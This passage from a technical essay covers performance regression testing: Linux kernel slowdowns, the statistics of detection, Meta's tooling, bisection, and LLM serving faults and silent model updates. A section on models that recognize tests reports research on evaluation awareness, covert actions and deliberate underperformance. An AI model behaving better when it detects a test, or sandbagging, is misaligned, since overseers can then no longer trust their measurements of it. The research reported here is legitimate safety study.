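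Three quarters of the operations had become slower over the seven years. Eleven changes explained most of the slowdowns: four security measures, four new features and three configuration problems. The worst configuration problem was a debugging feature that developers had left on by mistake. It slowed the tests by 50% on average, and Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, took 11 months to correct it. Another change, which tracks how much memory each group of programs uses, slowed one operation by 81% even for programs that didn't use the feature. Developers began optimizing it six and a half years after introducing it.

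Some slowdowns were deliberate. The patch against Meltdown, a processor flaw that lets programs read the kernel's memory, slowed the tests by 22% on average, and few operators would have wanted to do without it. A regression test can measure such a slowdown, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. The measurements can also show which code to change to reduce it. The patch against Spectre, a related flaw, slowed one system call by 68%, and Ren and colleagues cut this to 5.7% by rewriting the few places in the code that caused most of the delay.

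The slowdowns affected real programs too. Disabling all 11 changes sped up the Redis database by up to 56%, and by 19% on average across kernel versions. It sped up the Apache web server by up to 33%, and by 6.5% on average. The study used only two machines, both with Intel processors. Running old kernels on newer hardware also caused two of the three configuration problems. But 10 of the 11 changes had similar effects on both machines, so most of the findings aren't specific to one server.

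### How many runs a small slowdown requires

Two runs of the same version rarely take exactly the same time. If results vary with a standard deviation σ, and engineers want to detect a slowdown of size d, the number of runs they need for each version is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2σ² / d²

As in the canary calculations, a 5% significance level and 80% power make the first factor 7.85. With 2% noise and a 1% slowdown,

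n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.02² / 0.01² ≈ 63

| Slowdown to detect | Runs per version with 2% noise | Runs per version with 0.5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 6,300 | 390 |
| 0.01% | 630,000 | 39,000 |

If each run takes ten minutes, one machine needs 21 hours to test two kernel versions for a 1% slowdown and almost three months to test them for a 0.1% slowdown. The number of runs required is proportional to the square of the noise, so reducing the noise to a quarter shortens the test as much as using 16 times as many machines.

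*Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which Meta uses to replay recorded user requests on the old and new versions of a program before deploying the change. For one platform, it looks for increases in processor use as small as 0.01%. Such small increases matter because, as Belov notes, the platform runs on more than half a million machines, so 0.01% is equivalent to more than 50 machines.

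ServiceLab spreads its trials over many machines, which adds noise because the machines differ. Wang and colleagues analyzed millions of test records to find which differences matter. In a processor benchmark, the type of server, the processor architecture and the kernel release together explained 87% of the variation. Results were also much less consistent on some kernel versions than on others, with the standard deviation ranging from 9.5% to 52% of the average. Application tests therefore have to use the same kernel version throughout, while kernel tests have to use machines with the same server type and processor architecture.

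ServiceLab also tests the statistical methods it uses to detect regressions. In an A/A test, it compares a version with itself, so every alarm is false. It then adds an artificial slowdown to one side and checks whether the method detects it. No single method worked best for all services. When ServiceLab chose the method, it switched at least once in 90 days for more than half of the services.

As with canary metrics, more benchmarks mean more false alarms. If an update changes nothing, 500 benchmarks tested at the 5% significance level will produce about 25 false alarms. Engineers could lower the level to 0.01% for each benchmark, which would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but each benchmark would need about 180 runs per version instead of 63. Rerunning only the benchmarks that raised an alarm usually takes fewer runs. A second independent test at the 5% level would leave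 only one or two of the 25 false alarms.

### When the average misleads

The formula works best when results scatter around a single average. Red Hat's *mitigate newidle linux kernel scheduler regression* (2026) describes an update whose results fell into two groups. While testing a new release of the company's Linux, an engineer ran a database benchmark ten times each on the old and new kernels. The old kernel's results stayed within a 3% band. On the new kernel, the first two runs were about as fast as before, the next six were about 70% slower, and the last two were fast again.

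The new kernel was 42% slower on average, but no single run was close to 42% slower. The machine had two stable states, and something unknown moved it from one to the other. This is obvious from the full distributions but not from the averages. A tester who stopped after two runs would have approved the update. More runs in quick succession might not have helped much, because neighboring runs tended to be in the same state and so were far from independent.

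The fault was in the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs on which processor. Processors sat idle 85–95% of the time even though programs were ready to run. The database could still have answered every query correctly, so a functional test would not have detected the fault.

### Finding when the speed changed

A team that tests every new build can use the whole series of results instead of comparing only the last two. Change-point detection looks for where in the series the average shifted. One common method, the cumulative sum, subtracts the overall average from each result and keeps a running total of the differences. Suppose eight successive builds take 100, 101, 99, 100, 104, 103, 105 and 104 seconds. The average is 102, and the running totals are −2, −3, −6, −8, −6, −5, −2 and 0. The total is farthest from zero after the fourth build, so the slowdown most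 likely began with the fifth.

This lets a team find small slowdowns with few runs per build. If the team tests each nightly build once, the 63 builds before a change and the 63 after it provide nearly as much information about a 1% slowdown as 63 runs of each of two versions. But the team has to wait two months for the later builds, and other changes may alter the speed in the meantime.

Meta's FBDetect applies change-point detection to live services. It tracks about 800,000 measurements over time and can detect increases in processor use as small as 0.005%. On one of Meta's platforms, about a tenth of the roughly 800 regressions each year are between 0.005% and 0.01%. If undetected, these would together waste about 4,000 servers.

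To detect such small changes, FBDetect measures subroutines (named sections of a program) by regularly recording which ones are running on each server. If a subroutine uses 0.1% of a service's processor time, an increase equal to 0.005% of the total is a 5% increase for that subroutine. The noise is also much smaller at this level. If a program had k independent and equally variable subroutines, each would have 1/k of the program's variance, and the smallest detectable change would shrink by a factor of √k. This would help less with a kernel update that slowed every system call a little, because the slowdown would be spread over thousands of subroutines.

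Live services also have many temporary disturbances, such as failed servers and traffic spikes. In one month, FBDetect found 3.96 million short-term change points on this platform. After one filter discarded changes that later disappeared, about 10,800 remained. Further filters removed daily and weekly patterns, duplicates, and cases where programmers had only moved code from one subroutine to another. In the end, developers received 217 reports.

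Developers confirmed 49 of these as real regressions and 21 as false alarms. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether they were real, and did not act on the remaining 24. So 30% of the reports with a clear verdict were false, which is tolerable when tens of thousands of developers share the work. The evidence on missed regressions is weaker. Yoon and colleagues checked all four of the platform's recorded performance incidents in 2023, and FBDetect missed none that it should have caught. But a missed slowdown of 0.005% would probably never have become an incident, because developers would not have noticed it.

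### Finding the change responsible

Once engineers know that a slowdown appeared between two versions, they can find the cause by bisection. They test the version halfway between the two. If it is slow, the cause is in the first half of the changes; otherwise, it is in the second. They repeat this with the half that contains the cause. Because 2^10 is 1,024, a search through 1,000 changes takes about ten steps.

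Noisy measurements can produce a wrong verdict, which sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. If each verdict in a ten-step search is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time. To find the right change 95% of the time, engineers need each verdict to be about 99.5% reliable. For a 1% slowdown with 2% noise, this takes about 106 runs per step, or just over 1,000 in total, even if they already know the fast and slow speeds precisely.

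Red Hat had 18,848 changes to search, and bisecting them would have taken about 15 steps. A single step could take more than 12 hours, and because the fault was intermittent, a bad version might have passed the test. The engineer instead used a company database of earlier bisections to narrow the list to 35 scheduler changes, then removed these in groups. Three of the main suspected changes depended on each other so closely that the kernel would not compile with only some of them removed. However, one of the three could be switched off on a running machine, and doing so restored the speed. That change had been made to fix an earlier performance problem, in which idle processors wasted time looking for tasks to run.

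Standard bisection treats every change as equally likely to be the cause. *BISCEPTER* (2026) presents evidence against this assumption from 8,172 bug reports for Linux, a compiler and a database. Half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes. A search that starts closer to the newest changes needed about 26% fewer steps on average. The reduction may be smaller for slowdowns, since users can take much longer to notice a slowdown than a crash. For example, the debugging feature that slowed Ubuntu remained in use for 11 months.

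### Automated tests of Linux patches

Developers have tested Linux automatically for slowdowns since at least 2007, when engineers at Intel introduced a set of small and large benchmarks. The benchmarks caught several regressions before release, but Ren and colleagues found slowdowns that had persisted through many released versions. They note that a new version of Linux comes out every two to three months with 13,000 to 18,000 changes, while companies such as Red Hat normally spend 6 to 18 months tuning a kernel for their customers. Most versions therefore never receive systematic tuning.

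Automated testing has gone further with crashes than with slowdowns. The testing service syzbot runs generated sequences of system calls on the kernel and reports any that make it fail. *SoK* (2026) analyzes 6,946 Linux bugs that syzbot found and developers later fixed. Almost any input can serve as a test for crashes, since a crash always counts as a failure. But if a generated sequence takes 40 microseconds, testers need an earlier version or some other standard to judge whether that is too long.

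### Staging a new kernel across a fleet

No test laboratory covers every workload, so large operators also introduce new kernels in stages. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, first runs a new kernel on its own employees' traffic and compares processor use, memory use and file system behavior with the previous kernel. The new kernel then handles a small share of customer traffic in several data centers, then runs in one large data center, and finally goes everywhere. Cloudflare's later account of how it handled a Linux vulnerability describes a four-week cycle for updating and restarting the machines in its network.

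In *Scaling Kernel Monitoring @ Meta*, Poenaru says that Meta judges a new kernel by about ten measures of health, including crashes, lost connections and tasks that stop responding. The company compares these measures with fixed limits and with results from other kernels in the fleet, which usually runs about four major versions at once. The measures are better at revealing a broken kernel than a slow one. To judge speed, Meta relies on the teams that run each service to choose their own measures. Poenaru lists as an unsolved problem whether to stop a rollout when performance is disappointing or continue it to collect more data.

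The stages also differ greatly in size, which often makes them hard to compare (Crossley, 2026, *Detecting Unhealthy Kernels at Scale*). A small first stage without crashes is only weak evidence that the update doesn't cause rare ones.

Smaller changes are easier to judge. Meta can repair a running kernel with a live patch, without restarting the machine. *Kernel Live Patching (KLP) at Scale*, from the Linux Plumbers Conference, explains that the company compares machines that have the new patch with machines that have the same kernel and the old patch, so the patch is the only intended difference. A rollout usually takes about a week, although Meta could finish one in hours. Automation stops the rollout at the first bad result, and a person decides what to do next.

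A new kernel may suit most of a fleet but not all of it. When Meta moved to Linux 6.9, a new scheduler slowed its advertising service, so the service ranked fewer ads for each request. Meta (2026) reports that some machines had to stay on version 6.4, which left the company maintaining two kernels. The case also shows that a performance regression can change the output of a program that does as much as it can within a time limit.

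### The rule against breaking user programs

Linux developers follow a rule that a kernel update must not break programs that worked before it. The rule covers any behavior those programs depend on, even if nobody documented it. Suppose a monitoring program reads the third column of a file of kernel statistics, though no documentation guarantees the column order. If an update adds a column at the front and the program stops working, that is a regression, and the developers are expected to repair or withdraw the update. If no program reads the file, they can rearrange the columns freely.

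Under the rule, the behavior that developers must preserve depends on how people use the kernel. The rule also gives developers a test oracle without a full specification, because they can check whether existing programs still work. But nobody has a list of everything that users rely on, so developers often learn that they must preserve a behavior only when someone complains that it changed.

Kernel developers add system calls cautiously because programs come to depend on them. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (2026) reports that the number of system calls grew by only 26.7% between Linux 3.0 and 6.18, while the amount of code nearly tripled. The clone3 system call took almost a decade to go from proposal to release. Developers can change the code behind system calls much more freely, and these changes can affect speed even when every call still does what it did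 before.

The rule is harder to apply to speed, as a dispute in April 2026 showed. An Amazon engineer reported that the PostgreSQL database ran at about half its previous speed on a nearly finished version of Linux 7.0. According to The Coder Cafe's *linux broke postgresql*, the test simulated 1,024 clients on a machine with 96 virtual processors. Bisection led to a change that left fewer options for when the kernel may interrupt a running program. PostgreSQL protects some of its data with spinlocks, which make a waiting thread check repeatedly whether the lock is free. If the kernel interrupts the thread that holds the lock, all the waiting threads waste processor time until that thread resumes.

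TechFeed's *AWS Engineer Reports PostgreSQL Performance Halved By Linux 7.0* reports that the kernel developers seemed unlikely to reverse the change and that PostgreSQL might have to adapt. A strict reading of the rule would favor PostgreSQL, which had run at full speed before. But *preempt none is dead your postgres probably doesnt care* argues that the new behavior is fine for nearly every workload. A slowdown is harder to settle than a crash because a change that slows one program may help many others, so developers have to weigh users' interests against each other.

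### What the comparison depends on

Engineers can judge whether a new version is better than the old one by comparing a number such as requests per second, but that number has to measure useful work. An ad service could answer faster by considering fewer ads. Meta's XFinder, which collects and ranks ads, therefore measures both the number of ads it returns and its processor time.

Engineers must also be able to repeat a run under nearly the same conditions, or noise will hide the difference between kernels. Under the kernel's guidance on reporting regressions, as Belov describes it, a comparison is meaningful only if the two kernels have similar configurations. The machines don't have to be identical. When Wang and colleagues matched machines on the factors that mattered most, results typically varied by 5.7% across machines, about the same as the 5.9% variation on a single machine.

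A precise result can still be misleading if the test workload differs from the real one. On Red Hat's faulty kernel, the database lost 93% of its speed with 128 connections and 60% reads, but only 4% with 1,024 connections and 95% reads. A company that tested only the second workload would have found almost nothing wrong. Even recorded traffic can be unrepresentative. Tests of one ranking service at Meta missed regressions when they mixed requests from different clients in the wrong proportions. XFinder needs traffic recorded within the past hour to be accurate.

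Finding the cause also requires a record of every change and a way to test the versions in between. A customer who receives only the finished versions can establish that the new one is slower, but cannot bisect the changes between them. Even with both, there may be no single cause. Yoon and colleagues examined 61 real regressions that FBDetect had not traced to a cause and found that 28 had no clear cause, most often because a new feature had arrived through many changes at once.

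## Regression testing of models, prompts and serving software

Regression tests of a language model may check changes to the weights, the prompt or the serving stack. Like kernel tests, they require a measure of useful work, repeatable runs, representative tasks and a searchable record of changes. They also require the model to behave the same way in tests as it does in use.

### Why identical requests get different answers

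A setting called temperature controls how randomly the serving software picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

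A graphics processor that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same numbers gives exactly the same result each time, and the routines that generate text fix the order of their additions in advance. Many engineers had attributed differences in output between identical runs to parallel hardware, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions and such hardware might add results in whatever order they finish.

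The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Suppose a routine adds up 100 numbers for each request. If the server has grouped 500 requests into a batch, each processor core can take whole requests and add up their numbers in order. If there is only one request, most cores would sit idle, so the routine splits the 100 numbers into five groups of 20, adds up each group on a separate core, and then combines the five subtotals. The two methods can give sums that differ in their last digits. The same batch always gives the same results, but users don't control the batch size, so an answer can depend on how busy the service is.

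Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead from about 61.5% to about 34%. Even that may be too slow for a busy service. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs a repeatable answer forces its whole batch through the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking and correcting only the requests that need repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, which makes most standard routines repeatable because they already give a request the same result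 wherever it sits in the batch.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls batch size the largest cause of inconsistent outputs but also mentions caching, in which the server reuses work it has already done on the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of caching by sending every request alone, so that batches could not vary. Reusing stored work changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, and this alone could change the answer, especially in models with weights compressed to lower precision. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Few weight updates make that much difference, so engineers comparing two sets of weights have to run both on the same serving stack, preferably the one users will get.

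Repeatable serving is most useful for debugging, because engineers can reproduce a bad answer and trace its cause. It helps less when they compare two versions of a model. New weights shift every probability, and each repeatable answer is only one of many that slightly different wordings of the task would have produced, so the comparison still needs a lot of tasks.

### How many tasks a small decline requires

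Suppose the old version of a model passes 70% of the tasks in an evaluation, and engineers want to know whether the new version has fallen to 67%. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the formula from the canary calculations, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power, gives

n = 7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

tasks per version. Engineers can manage with far fewer if both versions do the same tasks. A hard task then counts against both versions equally, and only the tasks on which they disagree show which one is better. If they disagree on a share d of the tasks, and their pass rates differ by δ, the number of tasks is about

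n = 7.85 × d / δ²

With d = 10% and δ = 3%, this is about 870.

| Tasks on which the versions disagree | Only the old version passes | Only the new version passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 23% | 20% | 3,760 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 870 |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 440 |

The first row shows what we would expect if success on a task under one version were independent of success under the other. In that case, testing both versions on the same tasks saves nothing compared with using different tasks for each.

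Random sampling adds to the disagreement. If a model passes a task half the time, two runs of that task will give different results half the time. If a fifth of the tasks are like this and the outcome of the rest is certain, two runs of the *same* version will differ on 10% of the tasks. In that case, running each task five times and averaging would reduce the number of tasks needed from 870 to about 175. The total number of runs stays the same, so this helps mainly when good tasks are scarce. A smaller set of tasks is also less likely to cover what users do.

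Many deployers test with much less. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a core set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. With 200 tasks and 10% disagreement, engineers have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about six points but only a 27% chance of detecting a fall of three. A suite of this size is therefore good for catching gross breakage, but passing it is weak evidence that there has been no small decline.

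### Tasks that only the new version fails

An update can raise a model's average score and still break a customer's product. If 8% of tasks change from fail to pass and 5% change from pass to fail, the score rises by three points, but a deployer whose product depends on that 5% is worse off. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), as discussed by Chishti and colleagues, call these losses negative flips. Linux developers would treat such a loss as a regression to repair, whatever the gains elsewhere, but model providers generally don't promise to do the same.

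Some apparent flips are due to chance. In the example of a model compared with itself, 5% of the tasks would go from pass to fail. Engineers can check a suspected flip by rerunning both versions on that task. If each version is run three times, a task that both versions pass half the time has a one in 64 chance of showing three passes for the old version and three failures for the new one. A suite with 100 such tasks would contain one or two false flips on average, so three runs are not quite enough. With ten runs each, the chance for each task falls to about one in a million.

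Commey's experiments show how easily a prompt change can cause real regressions. Adding a set of general rules to the user's prompt cut a small Qwen model's score from 26 to 9 out of 30 on questions it had to answer from supplied documents, with citations. Stricter instructions about output format helped both tested models extract data. The 30 cases were variants of a smaller handwritten set, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent tests, but a fall of 17 is much too large to be noise. Averaging the scores from both kinds of task could have hidden the drop.

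Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest that deployers group their tests by the damage a failure would do. Each group gets its own threshold, and a "compatibility gate" sends any update that misses a threshold to a person for review. They tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable, while responses to requests for structured data changed more. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. A person might see nothing wrong with that output, but a program expecting the old format could crash.

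The thresholds in their example are stricter than their test could support. Even with five runs, a prompt that works 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing them all. A deployer needs 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a prompt works more than 95% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose thresholds by intuition and list calibration as an open problem.

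### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimized software. In August and September 2025, three faults in this serving stack overlapped. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of them.

The earliest bug began on August 5, when the routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, made this misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour of August 31 it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding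 agent, had at least one misrouted message.

On August 25, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault had been in the system for months. Before picking a token, the serving software discards unlikely candidates, and on TPUs it used a fast, approximate search to find the likely ones. A defect in the compiler, which translates the code into TPU instructions, could make this search drop the most probable token. A workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide the defect. On August 26 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after the search, and whether debugging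 tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. An agent that writes a stray character into a program may see the error message and remove the character, so the task still counts as a pass.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average. Suppose misrouting a request cut its chance of passing from 70% to 35%. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.28 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 420,000 tasks in each group. If 16% were misrouted, the rate would fall by 5.6 points, and 1,100 tasks in each group would be enough, provided that the test requests went through the live routing system. Comparing the two kinds of server directly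 would have taken only about 30 tasks on each.

Users noticed the faults, but their reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. The repairs also came piecemeal. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 9 that two faults were resolved and added on September 12 that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

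Anthropic fixed the routing, withdrew the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate search with an exact one. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, began running them continuously on live systems, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small part of a program against known results, and was relying on more evaluations instead.

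Hearn had a point. Unlike a summary of a lease, the output of this search can be checked against a known correct result, because a slow exact search finds the most probable tokens. Engineers could have compared the two searches on millions of cases without judging any text. They would have had to run the test inside the complete program and at many batch sizes, though, because the defect appeared only under some of those conditions. Much of a serving stack is ordinary software whose output can be checked in this way, so kernel-style regression testing suits it much better than it suits the weights.

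### Three product changes in 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse and users complained. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, while the models and the underlying service worked normally.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower quality. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

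On March 26 Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled old reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make resuming a session after an hour's pause cheaper, engineers had the program delete the older reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff.

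Few of those tests could have triggered the bug, since an automated test that finishes in minutes never leaves a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

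On April 16, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The instruction allowed up to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. In a later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The original tests may have lacked the right kinds of task or had too few tasks to reveal a decline of that size, and running the same tests for more weeks would have fixed neither problem.

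The changes looked like one vague decline because they began at different times and affected different users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside developer, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. Counting an agent's steps requires no judgment about whether its work is correct, so a deployer can do it for every session. But the count does not show whether the change in behavior is harmful, and Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in Laurenzo's report.

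Anthropic now has more of its staff use the same version as the public. It runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and gradually introduces changes that might lower quality, with a waiting period. It also gives its automated code reviewer more context. When engineers had Opus 4.7 review the faulty March 26 change along with the related code, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Fortune (2026) reports that the company rejected criticism that it had not been open about the faults.

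### Searching for the cause

Bisection, as engineers use it on kernels, assumes that a single change caused the difference in behavior. In both Anthropic episodes, several faults started and ended at different times, so that assumption does not hold. Bisecting the compiler fault would also have led to the removal of the workaround on August 26, although the defect itself was older.

Engineers can remove each line of a prompt in turn and measure the effect, as Anthropic did. For a prompt of 40 lines, at 870 tasks per line, this takes about 35,000 runs, and at the 5% significance level two harmless lines would, on average, look harmful or helpful by chance. Lines can also interact, and Anthropic found that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. If either of two lines is enough to cause the same harm, removing only one changes nothing, so this method misses both.

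Regressions are hardest to trace when they come from changes to a model's weights. A kernel developer can compile a version with half of the changes, but a model provider has to train one. Testing each change separately isn't enough either, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update. The deployer of a hosted model may not even know that the model has changed.

### Updates that nobody announces

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to models already in service. All nine offered versioned or dated names for their models. Five documented a way to request one fixed version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently stands for. The general name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been available since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. None of the providers gave outsiders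 a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the published safety evaluations. Six providers' terms of service also restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which could discourage outside testing.

Deployers thus have to trust that the model behind a fixed version name has not changed. To check this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the first output token. These probabilities fluctuate from request to request, so the researchers compared the averages of 24 requests before and after each point and flagged a change only if the difference was far outside the usual range. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring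 would cost about 14 cents per model per year, compared with $146 for an established method that compares whole answers.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. All but three affected models with openly available weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring OpenAI's models, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it works only where the service reports probabilities, which was true of 23% of the models the researchers could reach through one large gateway.

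*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes that last restriction. Its method searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two tokens, so that even a slight change in the model noticeably changes how often each appears. The method needs only the model's answers and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that relies on answers alone.

An alarm from either method means that something changed, but not necessarily for the worse. It tells a deployer when to run the slower and more expensive regression suite. There is evidence that an update can break a great deal. In one study, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues cite this drop as happening without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions,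 so it is not evidence of a silent update.

### Models that recognize tests

The ability to recognize tests changes from one version of a model to the next, which can distort comparisons between versions. If both versions behaved slightly better in tests than in use, by the same amount, the comparison could still be correct. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests that the model spontaneously remarked on fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Engineers who only searched the model's output for such remarks would have concluded that it recognized tests less often than before.

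Suppose, hypothetically, that both versions misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't recognize a test and in 2% when they do, and that they recognize tests at the rates above. The old version then misbehaves in 9.0% of tests and the new one in 6.4%. A regression test would show misbehavior falling by almost a third, although users would see no difference.

It is less clear whether real models act on recognition in this way. The most informative experiments change the recognition and observe what follows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. Abdelnabi and Salem altered internal activations instead, and the size and even the direction of the effects differed between models. Knecht and colleagues, however, found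 that stated recognition has little effect on behavior. These results may not conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using internal activations, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

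The risk from a model recognizing that it is being tested also depends on what the test measures. Recognizing a test does not enable a model to solve a hard equation, although the model might look up published answers or deliberately do badly. A test of whether the model deceives users is much more vulnerable, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well until it is over.

Measurements of recognition also have weaknesses. In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues found that every judge model rated coding sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, so judges partly react to writing style. Asking a model directly also raises a question it might not have considered otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.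 This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has an automated auditor recreate real tasks and compares each recreation with the record of the real session. Because the task is the same, any remaining difference comes from the artificial environment. The study found that having a model criticize and revise the environment can make it more realistic.

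OpenAI goes further by replaying real conversations, but an earlier model wrote the older replies, which weakens the test. When Li and colleagues used a different model to regenerate up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, traces of the original model remained. These traces probably matter less between successive models from one company, since in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* a detector classified replayed and live conversations as tests about equally often.

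A provider can also intervene in the model itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained the model to show it, whereas engineers working with an ordinary model would have no known answer to check against.

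Deployers cannot adjust a hosted model's activations, but they have less need to invent tests. A company that processes invoices can test a new version on last month's invoices, using the same prompt and format as its live requests, so the model has few signs that it is being tested. With an agent, the simulated tools may still reveal the test.

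## Fault isolation: confining a component's failures

Some faults get past every test and canary release. Fault isolation limits the harm they do in service by preventing one component's failure from spreading to others.

Fault isolation keeps one component's failure from disrupting the rest of the system. For example, a laptop's printer driver, the program that controls the printer, might sometimes write to the wrong place in memory. If the driver is isolated, the owner still can't print when it fails, but everything else on the laptop keeps working. Fault prevention would instead mean correcting the driver or writing it in a language that rules out such errors, and redundancy would mean keeping a second printer with a different driver. Engineers can isolate the driver without knowing why it fails, so the method looks well suited to components whose behavior nobody has characterized.

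### Boundaries in memory

Operating systems isolate ordinary programs by giving each one its own address space, a private set of memory addresses. The processor translates every address a program uses into a physical location, using a table that only the kernel can change. If a music player's table has no entry for the browser's memory, no instruction in the music player can access that memory. When a program uses an address missing from its table, the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the kernel.

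The boundary between address spaces makes communication slow. A call across it must enter the kernel, copy the data, save the processor's working values, switch memory tables and start the receiving program, then repeat these steps to return. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) estimated that such a call often takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as a call within one program.

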